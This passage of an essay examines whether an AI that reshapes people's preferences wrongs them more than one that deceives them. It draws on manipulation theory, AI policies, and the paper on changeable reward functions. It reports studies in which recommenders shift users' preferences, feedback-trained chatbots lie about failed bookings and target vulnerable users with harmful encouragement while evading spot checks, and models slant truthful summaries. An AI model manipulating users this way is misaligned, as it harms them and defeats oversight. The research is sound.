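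The second point depends on what people would accept. Two people who are courting usually know that each is trying to charm the other, and either can leave. Those who link wrongful manipulation to autonomy can therefore reply that the kind of manipulation an autonomous person would agree to is not wrongful. A resident who depends on one AI for her meals, company and transport has not agreed to anything similar, and she may have nowhere else to go.

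Sophie Gibert (2023) argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong merely because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it infringes some other right. If she is correct, comparing the AIs means asking which rights each infringes. The two that act while the resident sleeps plausibly infringe the same right, since both interfere with her mind without permission. An AI that lies to her while she is awake infringes a right not to be deceived. It is much less clear whether an AI that openly changes her tastes infringes any right.

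Defenders of autonomy also answer Buss by arguing that a false belief makes a person less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, even if it leaves her values and powers of reasoning intact. This argument bears on whether it is worse to shape what people believe or what they want.

### The case that deception is worse

That answer suggests that deception may be the more serious wrong. In the original example, where the true risk is 2 per cent, the deceived resident's own fear of accidents keeps her at home, so she gives up a trip worth 8 to her. Massimo Renzo (2025) describes manipulation as taking over a person's practical agency and turning it against itself, which fits her case. It doesn't fit the woman whose liking has fallen to 1, because she knows the true risk, wants to stay, and achieves what she wants.

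An informed-desire theory of well-being also supports this ranking, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, or in knowledge and friendship, can still agree that it is bad to make a person work against her own aims.

Two further arguments support the same conclusion. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, point out that people want not to have false beliefs for its own sake. If fulfilling desires is at least part of what makes a life go well, a false belief is part of the harm of deception as well as a cause of it. The lie about the road frustrates the resident's wish to see the coast and her wish not to believe falsehoods. It would frustrate the second wish even if she had planned to stay at home.

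The other argument is that a stranger who lies breaks an implicit promise, while one who tempts does not. Noggle notes that many people think anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that they believe it, and that language depends on people generally keeping this promise. He finds no such promise behind other kinds of manipulation between strangers. It would have to be enforceable, and to tell whether someone had broken it, we would need to know what he thought the other person ought to feel and want.

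Public opinion offers weak support for the same view. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and most other values each came up in under a quarter. But people wrote only a few sentences about whatever came to mind, and they may have thought of truthfulness because false answers are a familiar fault of chatbots. Nor did anyone ask them to compare being misled with having their tastes altered.

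The main reply to this is that the phrase "her own aims" doesn't specify when she holds them. When the AI acts, both women want to go to the coast, and both interventions thwart that aim. The deceived woman still has it afterward, but the woman whose preference was altered loses it and successfully pursues an aim the AI chose for her.

The reply is stronger when the aim concerns something other than a person's own enjoyment. Suppose a woman campaigns to protect a wetland, and a developer's AI wants her to stop. It could tell her, falsely, that the government has already protected the site. She would go home satisfied, but would take up the campaign again when she saw the bulldozers. Or it could gradually make her stop caring about wetlands. She would then watch the bulldozers without distress. She might enjoy her new interests just as much, but the wetland would have lost one of its defenders.

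The two further arguments also carry over to preferences to some extent. People may want nobody to secretly change what they love, and want this for its own sake. A theory that counts the desire not to hold false beliefs must also count this one. As for promises, Noggle thinks that friendship and other relationships based on trust contain an implicit agreement not to manipulate. An AI that listens to a resident's worries every evening is more like a friend than a stranger.

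These arguments do not show that either changing desires or deceiving people is generally worse. If an AI interferes with a minor taste that a new one can easily replace, the argument that deception is worse has some force, because the deceived person still lacks something she wants. If it interferes with a commitment to a person or a cause, new satisfactions do not make up for the loss, and removing the commitment looks at least as bad as misleading someone about it.

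### Four marks of AI manipulation

Noggle recommends that people examine their own motives instead of relying on blame and punishment, because it is so hard to know what a manipulator intends. That advice does little to help someone decide whether an AI system is manipulating its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks for features that an outsider might be able to check, and organises earlier definitions around four of them.

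One is incentive, which an AI has if influencing someone increases the reward it receives in training. In the residence, the AI has an incentive if its actions can affect its reward by changing the resident's attitudes. An AI may never act on an incentive, for example because its training was too short for it to discover the opportunity.

The second mark, intent, is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that influence people by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, but they don't claim that it has a mind like ours. One definition they discuss, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. An AI that dulls a resident's liking for the coast would meet this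 definition if it could have left her alone, can tell that she has stopped asking for trips, predicted that she would, and gains the use of a vehicle. A sincere steward could meet it too, so such intent is easier to establish than an intention to mislead.

Covertness, the third mark, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat it as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because people cannot consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. Covertness is difficult to measure, because asking users whether an AI has been trying to change them may itself prompt them to agree.

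The last mark is harm, which requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Comparing the resident with her earlier self would make any large change look harmful, even one that came from what she learned in the news. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how a person would have changed without the influence. Even with that estimate, somebody must decide whether the difference has made her worse off.

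Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four marks into a definition, and each has exceptions. An untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, with no incentive. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia, and many people regard that as beneficial. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret what European legislators might mean by "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It also warns that covertness is only a proxy and gives the wrong answer in some cases.

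All four marks apply whether an AI changes beliefs or preferences. A regulator who adopted them would look mainly at how and why the AI influenced someone, which is the right focus if the method matters more than the target.

### Where current rules draw the line

Suppose that an AI tells the resident it hopes she will come to care less about the coast, and that it has a selfish reason, because vehicles are scarce. Every day for a year it talks to her about the garden and says nothing false. Her liking for the coast falls from 10 to 1. The AI has an incentive and an intent, but it has hidden nothing, and whether it has harmed her is exactly what philosophers dispute. (An AI that says only true things can still choose which truths to mention, which raises problems of its own.)

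Company policies and European law leave considerable freedom to an AI that shapes what people want or believe. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026 version) describes how its Claude models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) serves a similar purpose for its models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) sets capability thresholds at which models require extra precautions. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain manipulative AI systems.

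| Rule | What the key passage names | Would it cover the open, truthful campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Beliefs and actions | Not as manipulation, unless the AI bypasses her rational agency |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Manipulation and human autonomy; OpenAI's explanation adds decisions | Possibly, because the AI steers her with an agenda |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Beliefs and behaviour | No, unless it could lead to severe harm on a large scale |
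| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Behaviour and decisions | Probably not |

None of these passages mentions preferences. Anthropic defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's "beliefs or actions" by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. The legitimate means it lists include evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. The AI could campaign for the garden using only these means. But if it dulled her liking while she slept, that would be manipulation under this definition, because it would change her actions without involving her reason.

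Anthropic also wants Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy", which includes being wary of promoting its own views. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could have an outsized effect on society. Nudging them towards new tastes could too. But the provision is about how people reason and reach conclusions, so only a generous reading would extend it to a campaign about what to enjoy.

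OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment does not define autonomy, so its effect on the campaign depends on whether autonomy includes control over how one's own values develop. OpenAI says elsewhere that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. This is the least favourable wording considered here for the AI in the residence, because an AI that announces its agenda still has one.

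A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if it has manipulative capabilities that could systematically and substantially change "beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold is exploratory, and the company says research in this area is at an early stage. It tests what a model could do if someone misused it, so it doesn't cover how a model should behave towards the people it talks to.

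Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects the person's autonomy. The AI that campaigns openly for the garden would probably count as lawful persuasion.

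Secretly changing a preference would not clearly fit the article either. The woman whose liking the AI dulled in her sleep knows the true risk and everything else about the trip, so in one sense her decision is fully informed. A court might answer that it was not informed, because she didn't know that the AI had changed what she wanted. The court would also have to find significant harm, which would be difficult because she would testify that she is happy at home.

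Research tools can also emphasize beliefs and decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics while they talk to an AI. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective, and it uses shifts in belief to test whether the warnings work. Measuring beliefs is reasonable in short experiments, which should not do participants lasting harm, but it would not detect a change in what someone cares about if her beliefs stayed the same.

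Rules about behaviour can apply to a changed preference once it affects what a person does, which may take some time. If an AI dulled the resident's liking for the coast in November, when nobody goes there, it would not change her beliefs about the trip, and would not affect her decisions until spring.

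## What does an AI do when it is rewarded for satisfying preferences it can change?

An AI rewarded for satisfying a resident's preferences might dull her liking for the coast, even if nobody built it to do that, because changing her preferences may be easier than satisfying them. Whether changing them increases the AI's reward depends on which preferences the reward is based on. They could be the ones she had before the AI acted, the ones she ends up with, or the ones she holds at each moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and others, provides a model for comparing these choices.

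### A model with more than one reward function

Engineers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

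A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set of conditions that the person can be in. Each condition, θ, has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action, which can change both the world and the person's condition, which includes the beliefs, moods and preferences that affect how she judges the world. The same event can therefore have different scores. A trip to the coast was worth 8 to the resident before an AI dulled her liking for it and −1 afterwards, so the reward the AI should get for taking her depends on which condition is used to score the trip.

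We could use an ordinary MDP by treating the person's condition as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that scores each step according to her condition at the time. This assumes that her condition at the time is the right one to use, which is the point in dispute.

Even if the AI did nothing at every step, the person's reward function could follow various paths over time, each with some probability. These probabilities are the model's no-influence baseline. A policy influences her if it gives the paths different probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

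Under this definition, the AI has not influenced a resident who tires of the coast on her own, however much she has changed. Side effects count as influence, even when the AI gains nothing from them. The definition doesn't imply that influence is bad, since a good teacher influences her pupils. Its weak point is what counts as doing nothing. If the AI in the residence did nothing at all, the residents might not eat. A video site has to show its visitors something, and the paper counts showing ordinary news as such a site's "inaction", but acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

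### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob content that promotes conspiracy theories. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it did and in his natural state if it did nothing. He scores the AI's actions as follows.

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him the content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

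Natural Bob and influenced Bob each also score the times when Bob is in the other condition. Natural Bob would not want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it even if he stopped being one. Natural Bob's scores are therefore highest if the AI never shows the content, and influenced Bob's are highest if it always does. This makes the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

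Suppose that Bob starts out in his natural state and that his condition at each step scores that step. This objective is called real-time reward. If the AI always shows the content, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores the remaining H − 1 steps at 100 each. The total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

while doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps, inaction wins by 20 to 0. Over three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and each further step adds 90 to its lead.

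Final reward scores everything by Bob's condition at the end, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight, while initial reward uses his condition at the start.

| Objective | Always showing the content earns | Doing nothing earns | Influence wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 100H − 200 | 10H | From the third step |
| Final reward | 100H | 10H | From the first step |
| Initial reward | −100H | 10H | Never, if Bob starts out natural |

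Final reward gives the AI the most freedom, because the AI can change Bob's preferences before they are used to score its actions. Initial reward protects Bob only because he started out natural. If developers learn his reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist, showing him the content earns 100 a step, so the AI keeps him as he is. In this case, called preference lock-in, the AI would even draw him back in against his new wishes if he somehow lost interest. Asking Bob again periodically might not end the lock-in, because he would ask to remain a conspiracy theorist if he still was one.

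An AI that maximizes initial reward may still change the initial preferences. Another of the paper's characters, Charlie, always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. By his original standard this scores 0, the highest possible score. But the anxious Charlie scores it at −5, because he is worried and still misses his target. An AI that served only Charlie's original preferences would make him anxious, because raising his target gets him to drink the two units he originally wanted.

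### Adding up the scores of different selves

Each step as a conspiracy theorist is worth 100 to Bob, and each step in his natural state is worth 10. One argument for accepting the real-time verdict, that the AI may do him a favour by converting him, assumes that the two Bobs score on the same scale, so that 100 from one means ten times as much as 10 from the other.

Another example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows how much depends on that assumption. Before an AI influences him, a man scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, he scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so he still prefers inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An AI that maximizes real-time reward would therefore influence him even though he never prefers it. If the scores measure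 his happiness, a hedonist could reply that he is better off, but if they are only the ratings he gives when asked, he may just be scoring more generously.

Bob could not protect himself by adjusting his scores either. Over 100 steps, real-time reward would favour influence unless natural Bob scored the first showing below −8,900. His influenced self could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

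Developers do not choose among these objectives explicitly, but their training methods resemble some of them. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward, since an answer can persuade or flatter the reader before she rates it. Training an AI against a fixed model of someone's preferences is close to initial reward. These matches are loose, because developers usually pool ratings from many people and do not record what condition each person was in.

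### Five other objectives

The paper compares five more objectives with these three. The table gives their advice on Bob if he starts out in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Advice on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would probably have been at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Can still call for influence, and gives up on helping people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
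| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step, but the AI must keep to the no-influence baseline | Leave him alone | Rules out welcome changes, and often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, with all later steps ignored | Leave him alone | Can still favour quick influence, and copes badly with long tasks |
| Privileged reward | One condition that the designers consider the right one | Depends on which Bob they choose | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
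| Pareto criterion | Every condition the person could reach | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Natural-shifts reward gives the right result for Bob because he would have stayed as he was without the AI. It would give a worse result for a teenager who was drifting into a cult, because it would score an offer of help by the preferences the teenager would have after converting. It also leads the AI to frighten Charlie, who would otherwise have kept wanting two units of water. The constrained version avoids this by forbidding all influence on preferences, but that would also prevent a tutor from interesting a pupil in history.

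The Pareto criterion, which the paper proposes, allows influence if nobody the person could become would object. A policy π passes if

expected total under R_θ with π ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ

The AI then picks a policy that passes, so long as no other passing policy scores higher by one reward function and at least as high by all the rest. This rule never requires comparing one self's score of 100 with another's score of 10. It lets an AI help Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

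Bob's selves reach no such agreement. Showing him any conspiracy content lowers the total by natural Bob's scores, so only inaction passes. A single self can veto an action, even a self that nobody would trust. If a smoker has asked for help quitting, for example, the self that craves a cigarette could block that help.

Besides being too cautious, the criterion lets the AI frighten Charlie. Whatever his target, he would rather drink two units than one, so none of his possible selves objects. Yet his score at the time falls from −1 to −5. Each self judges how much he drinks and takes its own level of anxiety as given, so none of them counts the harm of becoming anxious. A meta-preference might capture that harm, but the model doesn't explicitly include one.

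### Why planning less far ahead is not enough

Influence did not pay with Bob under real-time reward until the third step, which suggests that a system that plans only a step or two ahead might be safe. Theorem 1 in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives some support to this idea by showing what long horizons do. It covers finite cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, one particular action moves her from the first to the second, she cannot go back, and nothing is left to chance. Let r₀ be the best long-run average reward per step that the AI can earn without influencing her, and r₁ an average it could earn after influencing her, with each step scored in real time. The theorem says that if

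r₁ > r₀

then, for any sufficiently long horizon, every best policy influences her.

The reason is that the AI loses reward once, when it influences someone, and gains reward at every later step. Suppose that weaning the resident off the coast loses an AI 300 in reward, and that each day afterwards earns it 11 instead of 10. It breaks even after 300 days, so it will influence her if it plans several years ahead but not if it plans only a month ahead. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but influencing him starts to produce a net gain at his third step, also because the later gains add up.

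Shortening the horizon prevents influence that takes many steps to carry out or to be rewarded, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Under final reward, converting Bob is rewarded within a single step. Clickbait also gets an immediate click, but disappointed users later stop trusting the site. A recommender optimized only for the next click will therefore serve clickbait, while one optimized over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let the system learn how to make viewing addictive.

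Engineers may not know how far ahead a system in effect plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. That length depends on the later videos and on how the viewer responds to them. Suppose engineers run such a system, record the sessions, retrain its predictions on them, and repeat. Each round finds better choices given what happened after the previous round's choices, which is a standard way to compute the best long-term policy. With accurate enough predictions, a system that only picks the next video would end up acting as if it had planned the entire session. Real recommenders have imperfect predictions and changing audiences, and when the paper appeared in 2024, nobody had measured how much these weaken the effect.

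### Diana's trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will leave her energised, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

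Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the trainer's actions change her exactly as the conspiracy content changes him. Many people would still want the AI to nudge her and leave him alone. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximizes real-time reward influences them both, and one that maximizes initial reward leaves them both alone. If the right answers differ, no general formula for combining the scores can give both, because the two cases have the same mathematical structure. This is the paper's most important moral result, but it depends on that condition. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect a tired woman's wish to be left alone will treat Diana like Bob and see no conflict.

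A natural objection is that the model leaves something out. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer for this very purpose, or natural Bob would feel far more strongly than tired Diana does, so accurate scores would differ. The paper accepts that a fuller description might separate the cases. It replies that developers would have to learn everything morally relevant from people and include it in the scores, and that no known method of learning rewards is close to doing this. Developers of a single product can avoid the difficulty by choosing the objective by hand, and someone who builds only fitness trainers may never have to think about Bob. But a social media feed affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and one objective has to cover them all.

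Bob's new outlook, unlike Diana's, presumably rests on false beliefs, which bears on whether changing beliefs is worse than changing preferences. A model that recorded beliefs separately could tell these two cases apart, but not every such pair. Suppose the AI gets Bob hooked on slot machines whose odds he knows. The same numbers could describe him, and he would be no more misinformed than Diana, yet most people would still object. Their objection must then depend on something other than false beliefs, such as how the change came about or what he has turned into.

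### Simulated users of a recommender

These examples show what the best policy would be, but a real system might never find it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test whether trained recommenders do. At each step the recommender offered a selection of content and the user picked an item. Users gradually moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to serve well. Some preferences also made their choices more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences, as Russell had warned.

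The researchers scored the content users chose against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had picked content at random. They used the random recommender to approximate having no influence.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content |
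|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement at the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, but rewarded on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored highest when judged by the preferences users held at the time. It did so by drawing users towards similar preferences, far from their original ones. Judged by those original preferences, its content had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. When Carroll and colleagues rewarded the long-term system equally on all three measures, it stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, a loss they call slight but one that a company dependent on engagement might not accept.

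These users came to want what they expected the recommender to keep offering, so it changed their preferences partly by changing their beliefs about what was available. An AI that controlled a resident's outings could do the same by rarely offering one.

The results show that a recommender can learn through ordinary training to act on an influence incentive, but not how often such incentives exist. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on one, and they say that real settings may differ. Their safeguard also depends on users' preferences, which a company would have to estimate from past choices. When the researchers used such estimates, they still ranked the recommenders correctly, but they scored the unrestrained system at 1.28 by users' initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08.

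### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been safety-trained, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from other language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining in all four settings they tested.

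| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user reveals a political opinion in a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |

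In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly catered to what users already wanted or thought. The false booking confirmation changed what the user believed. Only the last setting resembles Bob's case, because the chatbot affected what the user did, and her experience of doing it then raised her later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They did not measure whether any user's fundamental preferences changed. The experiment is therefore evidence that chatbots learn to influence the source of their reward, but only weak evidence that they learn to do it by changing what people care about.

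The chatbot also learned to target the users who rewarded harmful encouragement. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users reward it, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harm among these users and gave nearly everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, and an inspector who sampled conversations at random would probably have approved the trained one.

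When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate her for that purpose. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it suggests that a keeper trained on approval might describe itself as a steward even in notes the residents never see.

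The experiment had no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the chatbots noticeably more harmful, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. However, they found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which used real evaluators and found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right.

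Williams and colleagues had trouble removing the behaviour. Mixing in safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling. For example, it asked whether they were sure about New York in such weather, a question that contained nothing false if the weather was bad.

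## Could an AI choose what people come to want by telling only truths?

An AI can talk someone out of a trip without saying anything false, as the booking chatbot's question about the weather in New York showed. This is a problem for a rule that designers might otherwise like, which we can call the belief-only rule. It says that a steward may improve what people believe by giving them true and relevant information, but may not alter what they care about in any other way. The rule forbids both the lie about the road and the dulling of the resident's liking for the coast. Whether it would protect her from a more capable AI depends on how much an adviser can achieve by choosing which truths to tell.

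### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that choosing which evidence to gather can steer even a perfect reasoner. In their example, a judge must convict or acquit. She thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Everyone knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that he wants a conviction.

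Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30 per cent chance of guilt is below her threshold for conviction. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| Of 100 defendants | Evidence incriminates | Evidence clears | Total |
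|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent. The investigation does not make her verdicts more accurate. She would be right 70 times if she acquitted everyone, and she is right 70 times now, about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits.

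Bayes's rule does limit the prosecutor. The judge's estimates of guilt must average out to the figure she started with (60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 0.3). He gains because she switches from acquitting to convicting at 50 per cent, and he raises her estimate to exactly that level for 60 defendants. She becomes certain that the other 40 are innocent, but he loses no convictions because she would have acquitted them anyway.

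A keeper could do the same to the resident. She values the outing at 10 and an accident at −100, so she has no reason to travel once the risk reaches 10 per cent. Suppose the road is icy one day in ten, when the risk is 20 per cent, and is otherwise safe. The average risk is then 2 per cent, as before. The AI installs a sensor that warns her on every icy day and on one clear day in nine, and it tells her that the sensor works this way. Over 100 days she gets 20 warnings, half of them on icy days, so a warning means a risk of 10 per cent and she stays in. An accurate sensor would have kept her in for only 10 days. Her 80 safe trips are worth 800 in total, the same as 100 trips worth 8 each without a sensor.

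The listener's position is weaker partly because the adviser moves first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports support for this from tests with two reasoning models. If the judge could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 75 per cent, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, and the judge would be right in 90 cases out of 100. But she would need to know what standard to demand. In the forum post *bayesian persuasion*, an economist who applies the model to persuasive AI doubts that anyone could usually list all the possible states of the world, as the model requires. Outside a courtroom, then, the listener may not know which tests the adviser could have run.

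### Facts in a chosen order

The order and wording of facts make no difference to a perfect reasoner, but they affect people. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models with a goal use order and wording to serve it when nobody has instructed them to mislead. The study used 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Twelve models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, summarised the same facts once neutrally and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol.

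The models left almost nothing out. They included unfavourable facts 99.6 per cent of the time in neutral summaries and 98.5 per cent of the time when they had a goal. But with a goal, 11 of the 12 models moved favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones by a statistically significant amount, and all 12 worded the facts in a way that suited the institution. For example, a model might call a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios. The main results don't measure how readers responded to the summaries, and a language model did the scoring. Still, someone who enforced the belief-only rule by checking facts would have approved nearly all of these texts.

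Models can also learn to persuade better through what they reveal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) based training exercises on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory and found that they made even a small model much more persuasive. But the listeners were other language models, and the 45 human participants only judged whether those listeners had changed their minds in a reasonable way.

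### When the truth leads to a new experience

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs, so the judge in their example cares about the same things throughout. Real advisers can change what people care about even by telling only truths, because people act on true information and some of those actions change what they want.

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person with one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they tell her no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does only the first, but Paul thinks having a child does both. A prospective parent therefore can't choose by imagining each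 future and picking the one she likes better. She doesn't know what having a child is like, and having one will change what she likes. Paul advises her to ask instead whether she wants to discover who she will become.

Some philosophers reply that prospective parents can learn a good deal from raising a younger sibling or listening to friends. An adviser's power depends instead on whether it can predict how a person's preferences will change. It doesn't need to know what parenthood feels like, since records of other people may be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Richard Pettigrew recommends that choosers use such records themselves, while Sarah Moss warns that a person may belong to an unusual group that the general figures don't fit. An AI that has watched someone for years might be able to identify her group more accurately than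 she can.

Suppose the resident asks what she could do on Thursday evenings. A choir rehearses in the residence, and a sailing club meets at the coast. The AI predicts that a year of singing would lower the value she places on a trip to the coast from 10 to 6, and that a year of sailing would raise it to 20. She has a 70 per cent chance of taking up whichever activity she hears about first and a 20 per cent chance of taking up the other. The AI therefore cuts her chance of taking up sailing from 70 per cent to 20 per cent by mentioning the choir first. It has told her only the truth, and if she looks back as a contented singer, she will find no false belief to correct.

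Asking which life she would judge better may not help. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) argues that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Nothing like Bayes's rule limits the AI here either. The judge's estimates of guilt had to average 30 per cent, but the resident's liking for the coast need not average 10. If every truthful suggestion the AI can make would lower her liking, it will fall whichever one she takes up.

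The change can come gradually, without one dramatic choice. The encyclopedia entry describes how love transforms people through coffee and then dinner, though no single step is transformative. Suppose an adviser chooses between two true remarks each day. After 20 days it has chosen one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If one sequence in 10,000 would leave the resident indifferent to the coast, about 100 sequences would do so. An adviser choosing at random would almost never pick one of them, but an adviser with perfect foresight could do so every time.

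Nobody has shown that an AI has foresight of that kind. Evidence about transformative experiences is thin because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, researchers can rarely produce them on demand, except with psychedelic drugs. Groups may also be predictable when individuals are not, so an AI might be able to shift what a whole residence cares about, by mentioning the choir first to every resident, long before it could foresee how any one of them would change.

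### Why silence is not neutral

If the AI mentions neither the choir nor the sailing club, it is still choosing among options with predictable results, provided it can foresee what the resident will come to want in that case too.

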